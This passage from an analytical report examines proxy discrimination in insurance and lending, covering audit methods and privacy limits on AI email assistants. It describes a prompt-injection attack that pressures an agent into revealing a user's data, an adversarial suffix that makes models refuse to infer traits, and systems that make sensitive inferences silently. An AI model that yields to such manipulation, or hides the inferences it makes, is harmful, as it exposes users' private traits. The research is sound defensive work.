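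Requiring intent protects decision-makers who have an honest reason for using a factor, and it fits the ordinary idea that people are to blame for what they mean to do. However, under this requirement Dana's insurer did nothing wrong, because it only told an algorithm to predict claims. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, argues that intent should not matter. He compares the decision-maker to an army that bombs a munitions factory and foreseeably kills 100 civilians. If guided missiles could destroy the factory and kill only 50, the army should use them, whatever its intentions. Prince and Schwarcz similarly argue that laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes for people with those traits, so how those outcomes arise is secondary.

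**Outcomes.** A definition could also depend only on results, whatever the mechanism. Demographic parity, for example, requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. An assessor needs only the prices and the trait to check this, and can detect harm without having to explain it. Legal rules on disparate impact also start from outcomes, but they usually allow a defence of business need. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), for example, require a practice with a disparate impact to be necessary for a substantial, legitimate purpose, as the Division explained in a notice of November 2024.

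The main objection to a test based on outcomes alone is that prices can fail it without involving a proxy. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the trait adds nothing to the prediction once the insurer has the permitted data. A price based on that data still fails demographic parity. It also fails two other common tests, one comparing prices among people with equal claims and the other comparing claims among people with equal prices. Under demographic parity, one insurer could use a risk factor that another could not, merely because the factor correlated slightly with the trait among the second insurer's customers.

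Avoiding proxies does not guarantee equal outcomes either. *What is fair?* gives an example in which women of childbearing age cost more to insure than men of the same age, but costs also rise with age and the male customers are older. When age and sex are strongly correlated, the discrimination-free price leaves a larger gap between men's and women's average premiums than a price that ignores sex. An insurer can equalise the averages by adjusting people's data or prices according to their sex, but may then treat individuals differently because of a protected trait.

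*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram of causes and effects. A proxy is an effect of the trait that somebody has chosen to label as a proxy. A model discriminates by proxy if directly changing the proxy would change its predictions. This is close to what Dana would want to know, which is whether she would have paid less without the reminder. But the test needs a correct diagram, and Lindholm and colleagues doubt that insurers can usually draw one, because many correlations in their data only reflect which customers they happen to attract.

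This definition could also miss Dana's reminder. Suppose she went to the clinic because her mother had cancer. A gene variant led to her mother's cancer, which led to the appointment, and Dana may have inherited the variant. The reminder is then strong evidence about Dana's genes, but her own genes did not cause it, so a definition that only covers a trait's effects would not count it as a proxy.

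Fagan proposes comparing a model with the available alternatives. He imagines a bank whose model predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both predictors lose all their predictive power when a statistician adds marital status to the model, so they are proxies for it. Fagan then supposes that military service, which is unrelated to marital status, predicts defaults equally well. The bank should switch to it, because it would get the same accuracy with less discrimination.

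This gives a court something practical to decide, but the example contradicts itself. If marital status fully explains defaults, a factor unrelated to marital status cannot predict them. A bank can find an equally accurate replacement only if marital status was standing in for something else the bank could measure, as sex stood in for height. Dana's case has no such replacement, because any data that predicted her costs as well as the reminder did would have to reveal as much about her genes. Fagan also suggests capping how much a model may rely on proxies. A cap could protect Dana, but lawmakers would have to decide how much accuracy insurers should give up.

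## Testing a pricing or screening model for proxy discrimination

An auditor with the right data can test a model for proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it. The audit has five steps:

1. Obtain the protected trait for a sample of past customers, or estimate it.
2. Compare what different groups pay, among people with similar permitted risk factors.
3. Refit the model with the trait included and see whether the suspect factor still predicts claims.
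4. Look for a less harmful model of similar accuracy.
5. Record the results and the decision.

The first step is often the hardest. To see how the others work, suppose a research hospital, with the applicants' consent, tells an auditor which of the 1,000 applicants to Dana's insurer are carriers.

### Comparing what people pay

Carriers pay this insurer 358 on average, and non-carriers pay 116. With real customers, permitted factors such as age could explain some of a gap like this, so the auditor would compare carriers with non-carriers of the same age who want the same cover. But the auditor must not also match people on the suspect factor, which here is the clinic reminder. Everyone with a reminder pays 420, carrier or not, so the auditor would find no gap among them.

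A gap that remains after matching is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the insurer uses a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz suggest one way to choose which gaps to investigate first. Two similar large employers might both use AI in hiring, but one provides generous health insurance while the other leaves its staff to buy their own. If the first hires far fewer people who have had genetic tests, its model may be screening out people likely to have high medical bills in the future. Outsiders could compare the employers without seeing either model, though they would need data on whom each one hired.

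### Refitting the model

When the insurer's model leaves out carrier status, a reminder raises the price by about 311, from 109 to 420. The auditor runs the same algorithm on the same past claims with carrier status added, and the reminder's effect falls to zero. The reminder is therefore a proxy, because its entire effect on the price came from its link with the gene variant.

With real data, a factor's effect often shrinks but doesn't disappear. The surcharge for tobacco receipts fell from about 30 to 9 per cent after the correction for sex, so most of it reflected the sex of the people who smoke and the rest reflected smoking itself. A partial drop means the factor is partly a proxy. It shows how much of the surcharge needs another justification, but doesn't settle whether the insurer may use the factor.

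The US Federal Trade Commission's study of credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a person's credit history, is a detailed public example. The FTC (2007) obtained data on race and ethnicity from Social Security records and began with two simpler checks. It first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial group, because if they did not, they could only be working as a proxy for race. Scores predicted claims within every group. It also checked whether claims differed between groups, because otherwise scores could not predict claims by acting as a proxy for race. Black and Hispanic customers had higher claims for three of the four types of cover.

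The FTC then refitted its models with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. This table shows how much riskier the worst-scoring tenth of customers appeared than the best-scoring tenth.

| Type of cover | Extra risk before refitting | Extra risk after refitting | Share of the extra risk that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 70% | 73% | None |
| Injury to other people | 120% | 110% | 8% |
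| Collision | 103% | 93% | 10% |
| Theft and other damage | 95% | 74% | 22% |

The FTC treats the largest drop with caution because it had no good measure of how the risk of theft varies from place to place. Race may itself have been a proxy for living in an area with more car theft. An auditor who leaves out an important risk factor may mistake its effect for that of a protected trait.

Using credit scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10 per cent. When the FTC used only the part of the scores' effect that remained after refitting, the increase was still 8.9 per cent. By this test, most of the harm to Black customers did not come from scores acting as a proxy, so an audit that tested only for proxies would have missed most of it.

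Credit scores could also stand in for income. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, studied households that had bought both car and home insurance from one US company. They measured income by the median income of the local census tract and the insured value of the household's home. They compared the score's effect in models with and without income, and concluded that the score was not a proxy for income.

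This fits the FTC's finding that neighbourhood income made little difference to most claims. But a house's value is only a rough guide to its owners' income, and people who insure a house are not typical of poorer drivers, many of whom rent.

### How a refit can mislead

Rough measures can make a proxy look better than it is. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) explains that adding a badly measured variable to a model often corrects little of the error caused by leaving it out.

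Suppose the auditor had to ask applicants about their genes and a fifth of the carriers denied having the variant. Among the 920 people recorded as non-carriers, those with a reminder would cost 278 on average and those without one would cost 102, because 16 of the 36 with a reminder are really carriers. A simple linear refit would put the reminder's effect at about 128 instead of zero. The insurer could then argue that the reminder is a risk factor in its own right, although it is entirely a proxy for the variant.

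*Poorly Measured Confounders* recommends reversing the test to check whether the suspect factor is correlated with the trait, which is less sensitive to bad measurement. In this example, 64 of the 100 people with a reminder say they are carriers, compared with 16 of the other 900. The link is clear even though some people lied. But it shows only that the reminder could serve as a proxy, so the auditor still needs the refit to find out whether it does.

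The test is also hard to interpret when a factor and a trait predict claims equally well. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* uses the example of ridge regression, a common statistical method, which may split the weight equally between them. Whichever one an auditor started with would then lose half its effect when the other was added, so the auditor could not tell from the results which stands in for which. The answer is obvious for Dana's reminder, because a letter from a clinic does not make anyone ill, but it may not be for two habits or two illnesses.

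Factors can also act together as a proxy. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), removing one of two such factors and refitting the model increased the measured discrimination from 14.0 to 24.8 per cent. If Dana's insurer deletes the reminder, the auditor therefore has to test the model again, including combinations of factors such as pharmacy receipts and the mailing list.

Rare traits are also harder to test for because the groups are small. The audit of Dana's insurer depends heavily on the 20 people who have a reminder but are not carriers. They cost 2,000 between them, so a single extra claim of 10,000 would raise their average from 100 to 600 and make the reminder seem to predict higher claims even among non-carriers. The FTC had a similar problem when one person's very large claim distorted its estimate for Black customers in one band of scores. It measured the uncertainty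 with a bootstrap, repeating the calculation on 500 new samples drawn at random from the same data.

A decision-maker may also have no outcome data for the people it turned away. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull study this problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would misbehave before trial only if the judge releases them. Lenders likewise see repayments only from people they approved, so a refit on their records may provide little information about those they rejected.

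### Finding a less harmful model

An insurer that finds a proxy can simply delete it, but it then also loses whatever the factor legitimately predicts. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes only the proxy effect. The insurer first fits the model with the protected trait included. At Dana's insurer, this produces the formula:

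expected cost = 100 + 400 × carrier + 0 × reminder

"Carrier" is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. When the insurer sets prices, it enters the population average, 0.1, for every applicant. Everyone pays 140, which is also the discrimination-free price. If the insurer deleted the carrier term instead, it would charge everyone 100 and collect 100,000 to cover claims of 140,000.

Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with a US system that profiles unemployed workers, and IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the same correction for jobseekers.

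In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie used data from New York City's pretrial system to test two ways of removing proxy effects. Both would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

Prince and Schwarcz call the approach promising but list several objections. An insurer that learns how much carriers cost may be tempted to avoid them deliberately, and regulators may lack the skills to check complex models. They also cite Altenburger and Ho's caution that the method may not suit disparities caused by bias. If prejudiced managers have underrated staff with foreign accents, for example, a hiring model trained on those ratings treats the low ratings as poor performance.

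The method may also be open to legal challenge in the US because it uses the trait to neutralise it. Some scholars defend this as a form of affirmative action, but *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out that in doing so they implicitly accept that the correction discriminates against white people.

Removing proxy effects may not reduce the gap between groups much. The FTC built its own credit score from 15 of 180 variables, then repeated the process while controlling for race, ethnicity and income. The new model used 13 of the same variables, and the gap between Black and white customers was almost the same. The FTC then favoured variables that predicted claims but not race. This cut the share of Black customers in the worst-scoring tenth from 27 to 14 per cent, but made the model much worse at predicting claims.

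The FTC concluded that no suitable alternative was readily available, but acknowledged that somebody might find one. An insurer today can try far more combinations of data than the FTC could in 2007, so that result is a weak reason not to look. The choice is harder, as Fagan acknowledges, when the less harmful model is slightly less accurate. It makes sense for the company to decide before it sees the results how much accuracy it would give up, because afterwards it can choose a limit that favours the model it already has.

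The written record should include that limit, the definition of proxy discrimination the auditor used, where the data on the trait came from, and the size of each group. It should give the suspect factor's effect before and after refitting, list the models the company rejected, and name the person who made the decision.

Prince and Schwarcz would also require a plausible causal explanation for the factors a model relies on most. A life insurer that analyses photographs could explain that baggy eyes suggest a lack of sleep, but would struggle to explain why hairstyle matters. They go too far in arguing that a factor with a causal link to the outcome cannot be acting as a proxy. Smoking does make people ill, yet the surcharge for tobacco receipts mostly reflected sex. A causal explanation is useful, but it can't replace the refit.

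### When the model reads text

If an insurer's model uses a table of data, an auditor can remove or test the column that records a clinic reminder. This is much harder if the insurer gives a language model the emails themselves, because the clue to Dana's genes could be the clinic's name, a phrase about her mother's treatment, or the two together. An assistant's summary makes the clue even harder to find. If the summary reduces the reminder to "has some family health worries", a search for "genetics" will miss it.

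An auditor can test for proxy discrimination with paired texts that differ in one cue. For example, one copy of an invented mailbox could contain a reminder from a genetics clinic, and the other a reminder of the same length from a dentist. The auditor runs both copies through the whole system and compares the prices. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the auditor should run each copy repeatedly and use many invented applicants. Saving the assistant's summaries as well as the prices helps to show where any difference arises.

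Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending them matched job applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) develops statistical tools for using such experiments to detect discrimination by individual employers. An auditor with access to a model can send it thousands of similar applications, whereas an employer might notice if it received hundreds.

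Paired texts can also show whether a model reacts to how people write. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning anyone's race. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented criminal case, they convicted these speakers 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for speakers of standard English. These figures describe models that are now old, but the method works just as well on new ones. An insurer or employer that feeds people's own emails into a model should test for this, because deleting names and photographs would not remove the dialect.

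In a larger audit of hiring, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities, experience, education and skills. The models scored women higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower than similar candidates. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. An auditor who compared only Black and white candidates might have missed part of this, because higher scores for Black women could offset lower scores for Black men. The models are several generations old, and their successors may behave differently.

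A paired test shows that a cue changes the price, but not why. Dana's pair would differ by 311 whether the reminder stood in for her genes or for frequent doctor visits. To find out which, the auditor can treat the language model's output as a single factor, much as the FTC treated a credit score that condensed many details into one number. If the output no longer predicts claims once the auditor controls for carrier status, the output was a proxy for carrier status.

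### Testing without data on the trait

These tests require the auditor to know who has the trait, which the law may forbid the insurer to find out. In *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on insurance, van Bekkum (2026) argues that companies cannot test their data for proxies without sensitive data. This is a serious problem because an insurer that collects genetic results to prove that it doesn't use them also creates a new risk that they will be misused or lost.

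Instead of holding the data itself, the insurer could send its prices to a research hospital, which would match them with its patients' results and return only the totals. Totals protect people less when groups are small, since a total for two carriers reveals a lot about each of them. The hospital would also need patients' consent or another legal basis, and patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

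Auditors often estimate race, and a common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, does this by combining a person's surname with their address. Suppose that half of the people with the applicant's surname are Black, and that Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname gives odds of 1 to 1 that the applicant is Black, and the address raises them to 4 to 1, which is an estimated chance of 80 per cent.

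If the auditor counts everyone with an 80 per cent probability of being Black as Black, one in five will be in the wrong group. A strict cut-off also misses many Black people. In a study for a trade association of US lenders, Baines and Courchane (2014) found that an 80 per cent cut-off identified fewer than a quarter of Black mortgage borrowers. The lenders had an interest in discrediting the method, which regulators were using against them. But the weakness is real, because many Black Americans have common surnames and live in racially mixed areas.

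Auditors can avoid a cut-off by using the probabilities as weights, so that this applicant counts as 0.8 of a Black customer. Even with a large sample, this method leaves some errors. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) warns that one common fairness test gives unreliable results when race is filled in this way, unless the available data fully identify race. The method may also exaggerate a price gap between racial groups. If an insurer charges more in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, auditors who estimate race partly from address will tend to count more customers as Black where prices are high.

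Estimation helps even less in Dana's case, because the insurer can infer almost nothing about her genes from her surname and address. Its best clue is the clinic reminder, but an estimate based only on the reminder contains the same information, so adding the estimate to the model could not show which of the two matters. Estimates can therefore help with tests for race, but rarely with tests for illness or genetic status.

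In the EU, it is also unclear whether estimating a trait avoids the legal problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special category data, which includes data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health or genetic status. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) examines whether the restriction covers a surname or postcode that an auditor uses to estimate ethnicity. The European Court of Justice has read the rule to include data that can reveal such a trait indirectly.

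Some scholars fear that this would make almost all data special category data. They would limit the rule to cases where someone intends to infer the trait, or where the inference is reliable. An auditor who estimates ethnicity intends to infer it, so a test of intent would not exempt them. A test of reliability would be awkward, because the more accurate the estimate, the more likely the surname and postcode are to count as special category data. In Papageorgiou's view, the estimate itself falls under the restriction even if it is wrong.

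The EU's AI Act contains an exception that allows special category data to be used to detect and correct bias. Papageorgiou wrote in 2024 that it covers only high-risk AI systems and only data that is strictly necessary for that purpose. High-risk systems include those that price life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The European Commission proposed a wider exception in November 2025, so an auditor should check the text now in force. An insurer can test for discrimination by sex or age without the exception, because neither is special category data under the GDPR, though the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

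## Limiting what the assistant can infer or pass on

Dana would also be safer if her assistant inferred less or passed less on, because an insurer cannot use a clue it never receives. An assessor can judge any such limit by how much less a recipient can learn about the trait and how much usefulness the user loses. An assistant that read no email would pass on no clues from it, but it also could not find the date of a car inspection.

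It also matters who has to adopt the limit, because the company that provides the assistant may want the inference for its own purposes, such as choosing ads.

| Limit | Who has to adopt it | Does it stop a provider that wants the inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower mailbox permissions | The provider, by offering them, and the user | Only if the provider does not also run the mailbox |
| Rewriting text before the model reads it | The user, with software they trust | Only if the provider never gets the original |
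| Training or instructing the model not to infer | The provider | No, because the provider can change the model or the instruction |
| Separate memories for separate purposes | The provider | No, because the provider controls all of them |
| Processing on the device | The maker of the device or app | Yes, if neither the data nor the conclusions leave the device |
| Fixed answers instead of free text | The assistant's maker and the recipient | No, it limits only the recipient |

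Gmail users can limit what Gemini reads by keeping Gmail disconnected from it, but Google still stores their messages. They can keep their mail from OpenAI altogether by not connecting it to ChatGPT. Limiting the assistant doesn't help if an insurer buys the same information elsewhere. In that case, the insurer itself has to prevent discrimination, for example through discrimination-free pricing.

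### Giving the assistant less to read

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out that any email or attachment may reach the model unless the assistant's search is restricted. A narrower permission could cover one folder, one group of senders or the last 90 days. Someone who only wants help with flights could give the assistant access only to their airline emails. Its help with flights would suffer little, though it would miss a hotel's email about a late check-in.

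*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 audit of the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Twenty-one products let someone limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach, out of 28 to which such a setting could apply. Only 7 of the 30 offered a way to filter or mask sensitive data. The audit did not test whether the settings work.

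Few people would want to pick out the right emails for every task, so researchers have given that job to a model. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits the assistant into two models. The first sees the user's request and all of the user's data, and selects what the task needs, but it never sees messages from the third party, such as a restaurant or clinic. The second talks to the third party and has access only to that selection. If the third party asks for anything else, the user decides whether to share it.

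The split matters because outsiders can manipulate a model that has all the user's data. In one attack, a third party told the agent that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless it revealed that data. An ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94 per cent of the data it should have withheld under normal conditions, but only 45 per cent under attack. The two-model version protected 97 per cent, but was slightly less useful.

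Those users were invented, and their data came as lists of 26 facts, such as allergies, medications and phone number. A model can easily withhold one item from a list, but an email from a physiotherapist may contain both the appointment time, which the assistant needs, and the diagnosis, which it does not. Deleting the diagnosis may not be enough, since *InferPriv* found that removing a trait's name from the records barely reduced leakage. The paper suggests filtering out every sensitive record that a task does not require, but does not test this. Tighter limits can also make assistants less useful. In *GapLeak* (2026), they only partly reduced what web agents disclosed, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

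### Rewriting the text first

If the assistant does need an email, software could remove the revealing parts before the model reads it. Older tools blank out names, addresses and phone numbers. This does little against inference, because a revealing phrase like "hook turn" doesn't fall into any of those categories. In *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026), Microsoft's tool reduced an attacking model's accuracy on invented online comments only from 62 to 61 per cent.

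In 2025 Staab and colleagues proposed using language models for the rewriting. One model guesses the writer's traits as an attacker would, another edits the text to defeat those guesses, and the two alternate. Yan and colleagues build on this in *Stop Tracking Me!* with a two-part defence, TRACE and RPS.

TRACE rewrites the text. A small model, Llama 2 7B, picks out the 10 or 30 words, depending on the dataset, that get the most attention (the weight a model gives each word) just before it predicts a trait. A second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o, predicts the trait, explains its reasoning step by step, and then edits the text to stop that reasoning from working. This repeats for up to five rounds, ending earlier if the prediction becomes uncertain or the text stops changing. In one example, "a bloke in Montreal" who loves Sean Connery's Bond films becomes "a person in a city" who loves "famous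 movies", and the attacker's prediction changes from male to female.

RPS leaves the text unchanged and adds a string of characters to the end that makes the attacking model refuse to guess. A program finds the string by making up to 10,000 random changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The program needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so Yan and colleagues used RPS on open models but only TRACE on GPT and Gemini.

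The table shows how often each attacker guessed correctly on SynthPAI, the set of comments by made-up people, when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

| Attacking model | No defence | Staab's rewriting | TRACE | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 35.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 27.8% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
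| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 41.5% | 27.0% | 23.7% | 3.6% |

TRACE is an improvement here, but on another set of invented comments, Staab's method did slightly better against GPT-4o when GPT-4o also did the rewriting.

The near-zero figures in the last column make the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random, and when Yan and colleagues allowed for this, the figures rose to about 14 or 15 per cent. The attacker can also try to remove the string. With RPS alone on the other set of comments, Llama 2 7B was right 1.7 per cent of the time, but 27.4 per cent once the researchers cut off the last few characters of each text. When GPT-4o cleaned the text first, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0 to 33.9 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent with no defence. An insurer that badly wanted the inference would surely try something similar.

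Rewriting also works much better for some traits than for others. With Llama 2 13B as the attacker, TRACE cut correct guesses about location from 73.6 to 6.9 per cent, but those about income only from 51.3 to 41.3 per cent. Correct guesses about gender fell from 79.3 to 52.8 per cent. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the rewritten texts may have revealed very little about gender, although Yan and colleagues treat the gender result as a weakness of rewriting.

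### What rewriting costs

A model scored TRACE's rewrites for meaning, readability and invented content, giving them 87 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 81 when GPT-3.5 did. Yan and colleagues found that text was 98 per cent similar before and after RPS was applied. This is to be expected because RPS only adds a string to the end of the text, and it does not show whether an assistant could still answer ordinary questions about an email containing that string.

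These scores come from casual online comments, where a vague phrase like "a person in a city" is good enough. An inbox assistant needs the exact dates, places and names that rewriting removes, for example to handle a hotel booking. Other people also wrote most of the mail, and the provider may already have the originals. Rewriting therefore seems better suited to messages that the assistant sends, or to text that a user pastes into another company's chatbot.

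*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) notes that sending private text to an outside company to be anonymised undermines the purpose of anonymising it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite text on the user's own machine. They tested it against GLM-5, a much stronger model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5's accuracy at inferring traits fell from 62 to 26 per cent at the setting with the best overall balance, and to 19.5 per cent at the most private setting. But GLM-5 also rated how much of the original meaning survived, giving 61 out of 100 at the first setting and 42 at the second. Even at the most private setting, its accuracy on income fell only from 56 to 54 per cent. The small model has learned to hide eight traits, which do not include health or religion, and would need retraining to hide others.

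Each round of rewriting and checking was also slow, at 13.8 seconds per comment. At that rate, one round on a mailbox of 20,000 emails would take more than three days, although a sensible design would rewrite only the few emails the assistant retrieves.

When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the model only for making its training attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise the cues instead of removing them, and the stronger attacker recovered more of them on the harder texts. An assessor should therefore test any rewriting tool against a stronger model than the one its developers used.

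No setting fully avoids the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compared five levels of strictness on several commercial models and found that attackers' accuracy and the text's usefulness fell together. The middle levels seemed to offer the best balance.

### Can people spot what their text reveals?

Many safeguards end with the user checking a draft before it goes out, but the best evidence suggests that people mostly can't see what a draft reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short comments from SynthPAI, each chosen because a model could infer one of eight traits from it. For each of four comments, participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait.

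Participants spotted the right trait 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. Fourteen per cent of participants missed it in all four comments, which is about what chance would produce. Participants did best on location, at 67 per cent, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent. Frequent chatbot users did no better than other people.

Wang and colleagues then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28 per cent of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same simple request, succeeded with 50 per cent. Rescriber is a tool designed to remove explicit personal details. Among the comments in which it found something to change, it succeeded with 24 per cent when it replaced words with placeholders and 12 per cent when it used vaguer words.

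The successful rewrites removed the details that made the inference possible. One comment mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model could still infer Munich. A participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, which prevented the inference.

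In a sample of 124 rewrites, people paraphrased in 60 per cent, but only 37 per cent of those rewrites worked. Deleting words worked 63 per cent of the time, using a more general term 67 per cent, and being deliberately vague 71 per cent. These rates are useful for comparing strategies but are too high as estimates of success, because the researchers had aimed to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites.

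Participants were working on strangers' comments, so they might take more care with their own. But they knew each comment revealed something, and someone glancing at a draft email to a letting agent has no such warning. An assistant that asks for approval should therefore point out the words that reveal a trait.

### Google's guardrail and what silence means

Google relies partly on the model's behaviour. The guardrail Woodward describes, against unprompted assumptions about sensitive data, is a good rule of manners. Users don't want an assistant to bring up a miscarriage while suggesting a restaurant, and they lose little under it because they can still ask for the date of their next scan.

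The rule is a weak limit on inference. Neither Woodward's announcement nor the technical paper by Venkatachary reports how often Gemini follows it, and health is the only example of sensitive data that either gives. It is also unclear what counts as an assumption or as asking. If Gemini reads a diagnosis in a doctor's letter, it hasn't assumed anything. A health question on a web form that the agent is filling in might count as asking, and so might a question from a partner who picks up an unlocked phone.

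Gemini makes other inferences without being asked, and Google presents this as the point of the product. When Woodward asked for a tyre size, Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres and mentioned family road trips it had found in his photos. It could similarly leave pork restaurants off a list because of emails from a mosque, and the user would see a good list with no mention of religion.

A system can infer something about a user, store it and use it without ever stating it, so silence is poor evidence that no inference took place. Kochar and colleagues built a small demonstration in which a program infers facts about a user's health, money and housing from eight ordinary searches, on subjects such as the side effects of metformin (a diabetes drug), food benefits and signs of anxiety. If the user opts out of inference, the program stops saving its conclusions to a profile but still computes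 them. The search results are the same either way, so the user cannot tell the difference, which shows only in the system's logs.

Real products may have the same gap. The closest settings the audit found to a switch for inference were those that limit memory, in 18 of 28 products, and those that turn off personalisation from other data, in 11. Kochar and colleagues recommend blocking an unneeded health classifier before it runs, but concede that a general-purpose model may still make unrelated inferences while it answers a question.

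An assessor can also apply the paired-mailbox test for pricing models to the assistant itself. If adding a clinic's letter consistently changes which restaurants or holidays the assistant recommends, the letter is influencing its answers, even if the assistant never mentions it. If the recommendations stay the same, the assistant may still have stored a conclusion or passed it to another service, so the assessor also needs the provider's logs.

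A provider could instead instruct or train the model to keep sensitive inferences out of everything it writes. Instructions help, but in InferPriv's tests they removed less than half of the leakage on the first guess. A provider that wants the inferences can also drop the instruction, or run a second model without it on the same emails.

### Separate memories and local processing

An assistant could also keep what it learns for one purpose away from its other work, so that a conversation about a biopsy never informs a loan application. One reason to try this is that, in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), other models could infer more of the user's traits from the records of agents with a lasting memory than from those of agents without one. Instructing the agents on how to respond removed most of the difference, even when the stronger models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 made the inferences,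 with one exception.

Kochar and colleagues describe three ways to limit memory. The assistant can discard each conversation when it ends, keep an archive that only the user can open, or keep transcripts without building a profile from them. Under the strictest option, a vegetarian on a tight budget has to repeat this in every conversation. Someone might accept repeating details about health and money but find it maddening for food. Gemini users have a similar option in temporary chats, which do not use personalisation, although Google keeps them for 72 hours.

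Separate memories are easy to undermine. Summaries and search indexes copy what the memories contain, so each copy has to carry the same restrictions. The separation also has to cover the source emails, because an assistant that can search the whole mailbox while working on a loan can find a letter about a biopsy there, even if it keeps the conversation about the biopsy in a separate memory.

Processing email on the device does more to constrain the provider. Users, or experts acting for them, can inspect a phone or laptop to check that the assistant has not kept a conversation. Kochar and colleagues point out that users of a cloud service have to trust the company instead. Models that run on the device are usually smaller and slower. Local processing also doesn't limit what the assistant reveals in the messages it sends. An assistant running on a phone can still email a hotel to request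 a fridge for insulin.

### One bit for the lender

The assistant could also choose its replies to outsiders from a fixed list. For example, a lender might want to know whether an applicant earns more than 2,500 a month. An assistant that writes a free-text summary might reply that she earns 2,700, that her pay returned to normal in March after nine months of maternity leave, and that she makes regular payments to a fertility clinic. If the lender's system accepts only "yes" or "no", the assistant has to reply "yes", and the lender doesn't learn her exact pay or anything about the leave or the clinic.

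Information theory puts a ceiling on what such an answer can convey. If *p* is the share of applicants for whom the answer is yes, then:

information in the answer = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The result reaches its maximum of one bit only when yes and no are equally likely. A paragraph of free text can carry hundreds of bits.

But a one-bit limit can still allow a trait to be exposed, because whether a person has a trait is at most one bit of information. If one applicant in ten carries a gene variant, learning whether a particular applicant carries it provides only about 0.47 bits on average. A lender could ask "Is the applicant a carrier?" and get a complete answer while staying well within the limit.

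A badly chosen question about money can do nearly as much damage. Imagine 1,000 applicants, 60 of whom have recently taken maternity leave, and two questions that the lender might ask:

| Question | "Yes" among the 60 | "Yes" among the other 940 | Chance of recent maternity leave after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does monthly income exceed 2,500? | 36 | 658 | 5% | 8% |
| Did pay fall by over 40% for three months or more in the past two years? | 54 | 47 | 53% | 1% |

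Before either question is asked, the chance that someone has recently taken maternity leave is 6 per cent. The first question hardly changes it. A "yes" to the second makes recent leave more likely than not, even though the question sounds like a reasonable check on whether someone's income is stable. Anyone designing such a system should run this calculation for each protected trait before approving a question, ideally with real figures.

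The system should also fix the income threshold in advance and allow only one question per application. Otherwise, a lender could ask whether income exceeds 51,200, then 25,600 or 76,800 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers would place any annual income up to 102,400 within a band of 100.

Refusals can also reveal information. If the assistant may reply "cannot say" as well as "yes" or "no", each reply can carry up to about 1.58 bits. An assistant that declines only when the truth would reveal a pregnancy reveals it by declining. It is safer to decide which questions are acceptable without looking at the individual's data, and to refuse the others for everyone.

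The lender also loses the ability to see how the assistant arrived at "yes", so it cannot tell when the assistant has mistaken a one-off bonus for regular pay. The applicant should see the answer and the payslips behind it before the assistant sends the answer, since nobody else will be able to notice the mistake.

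## Applying the rules on reading messages and inferring traits

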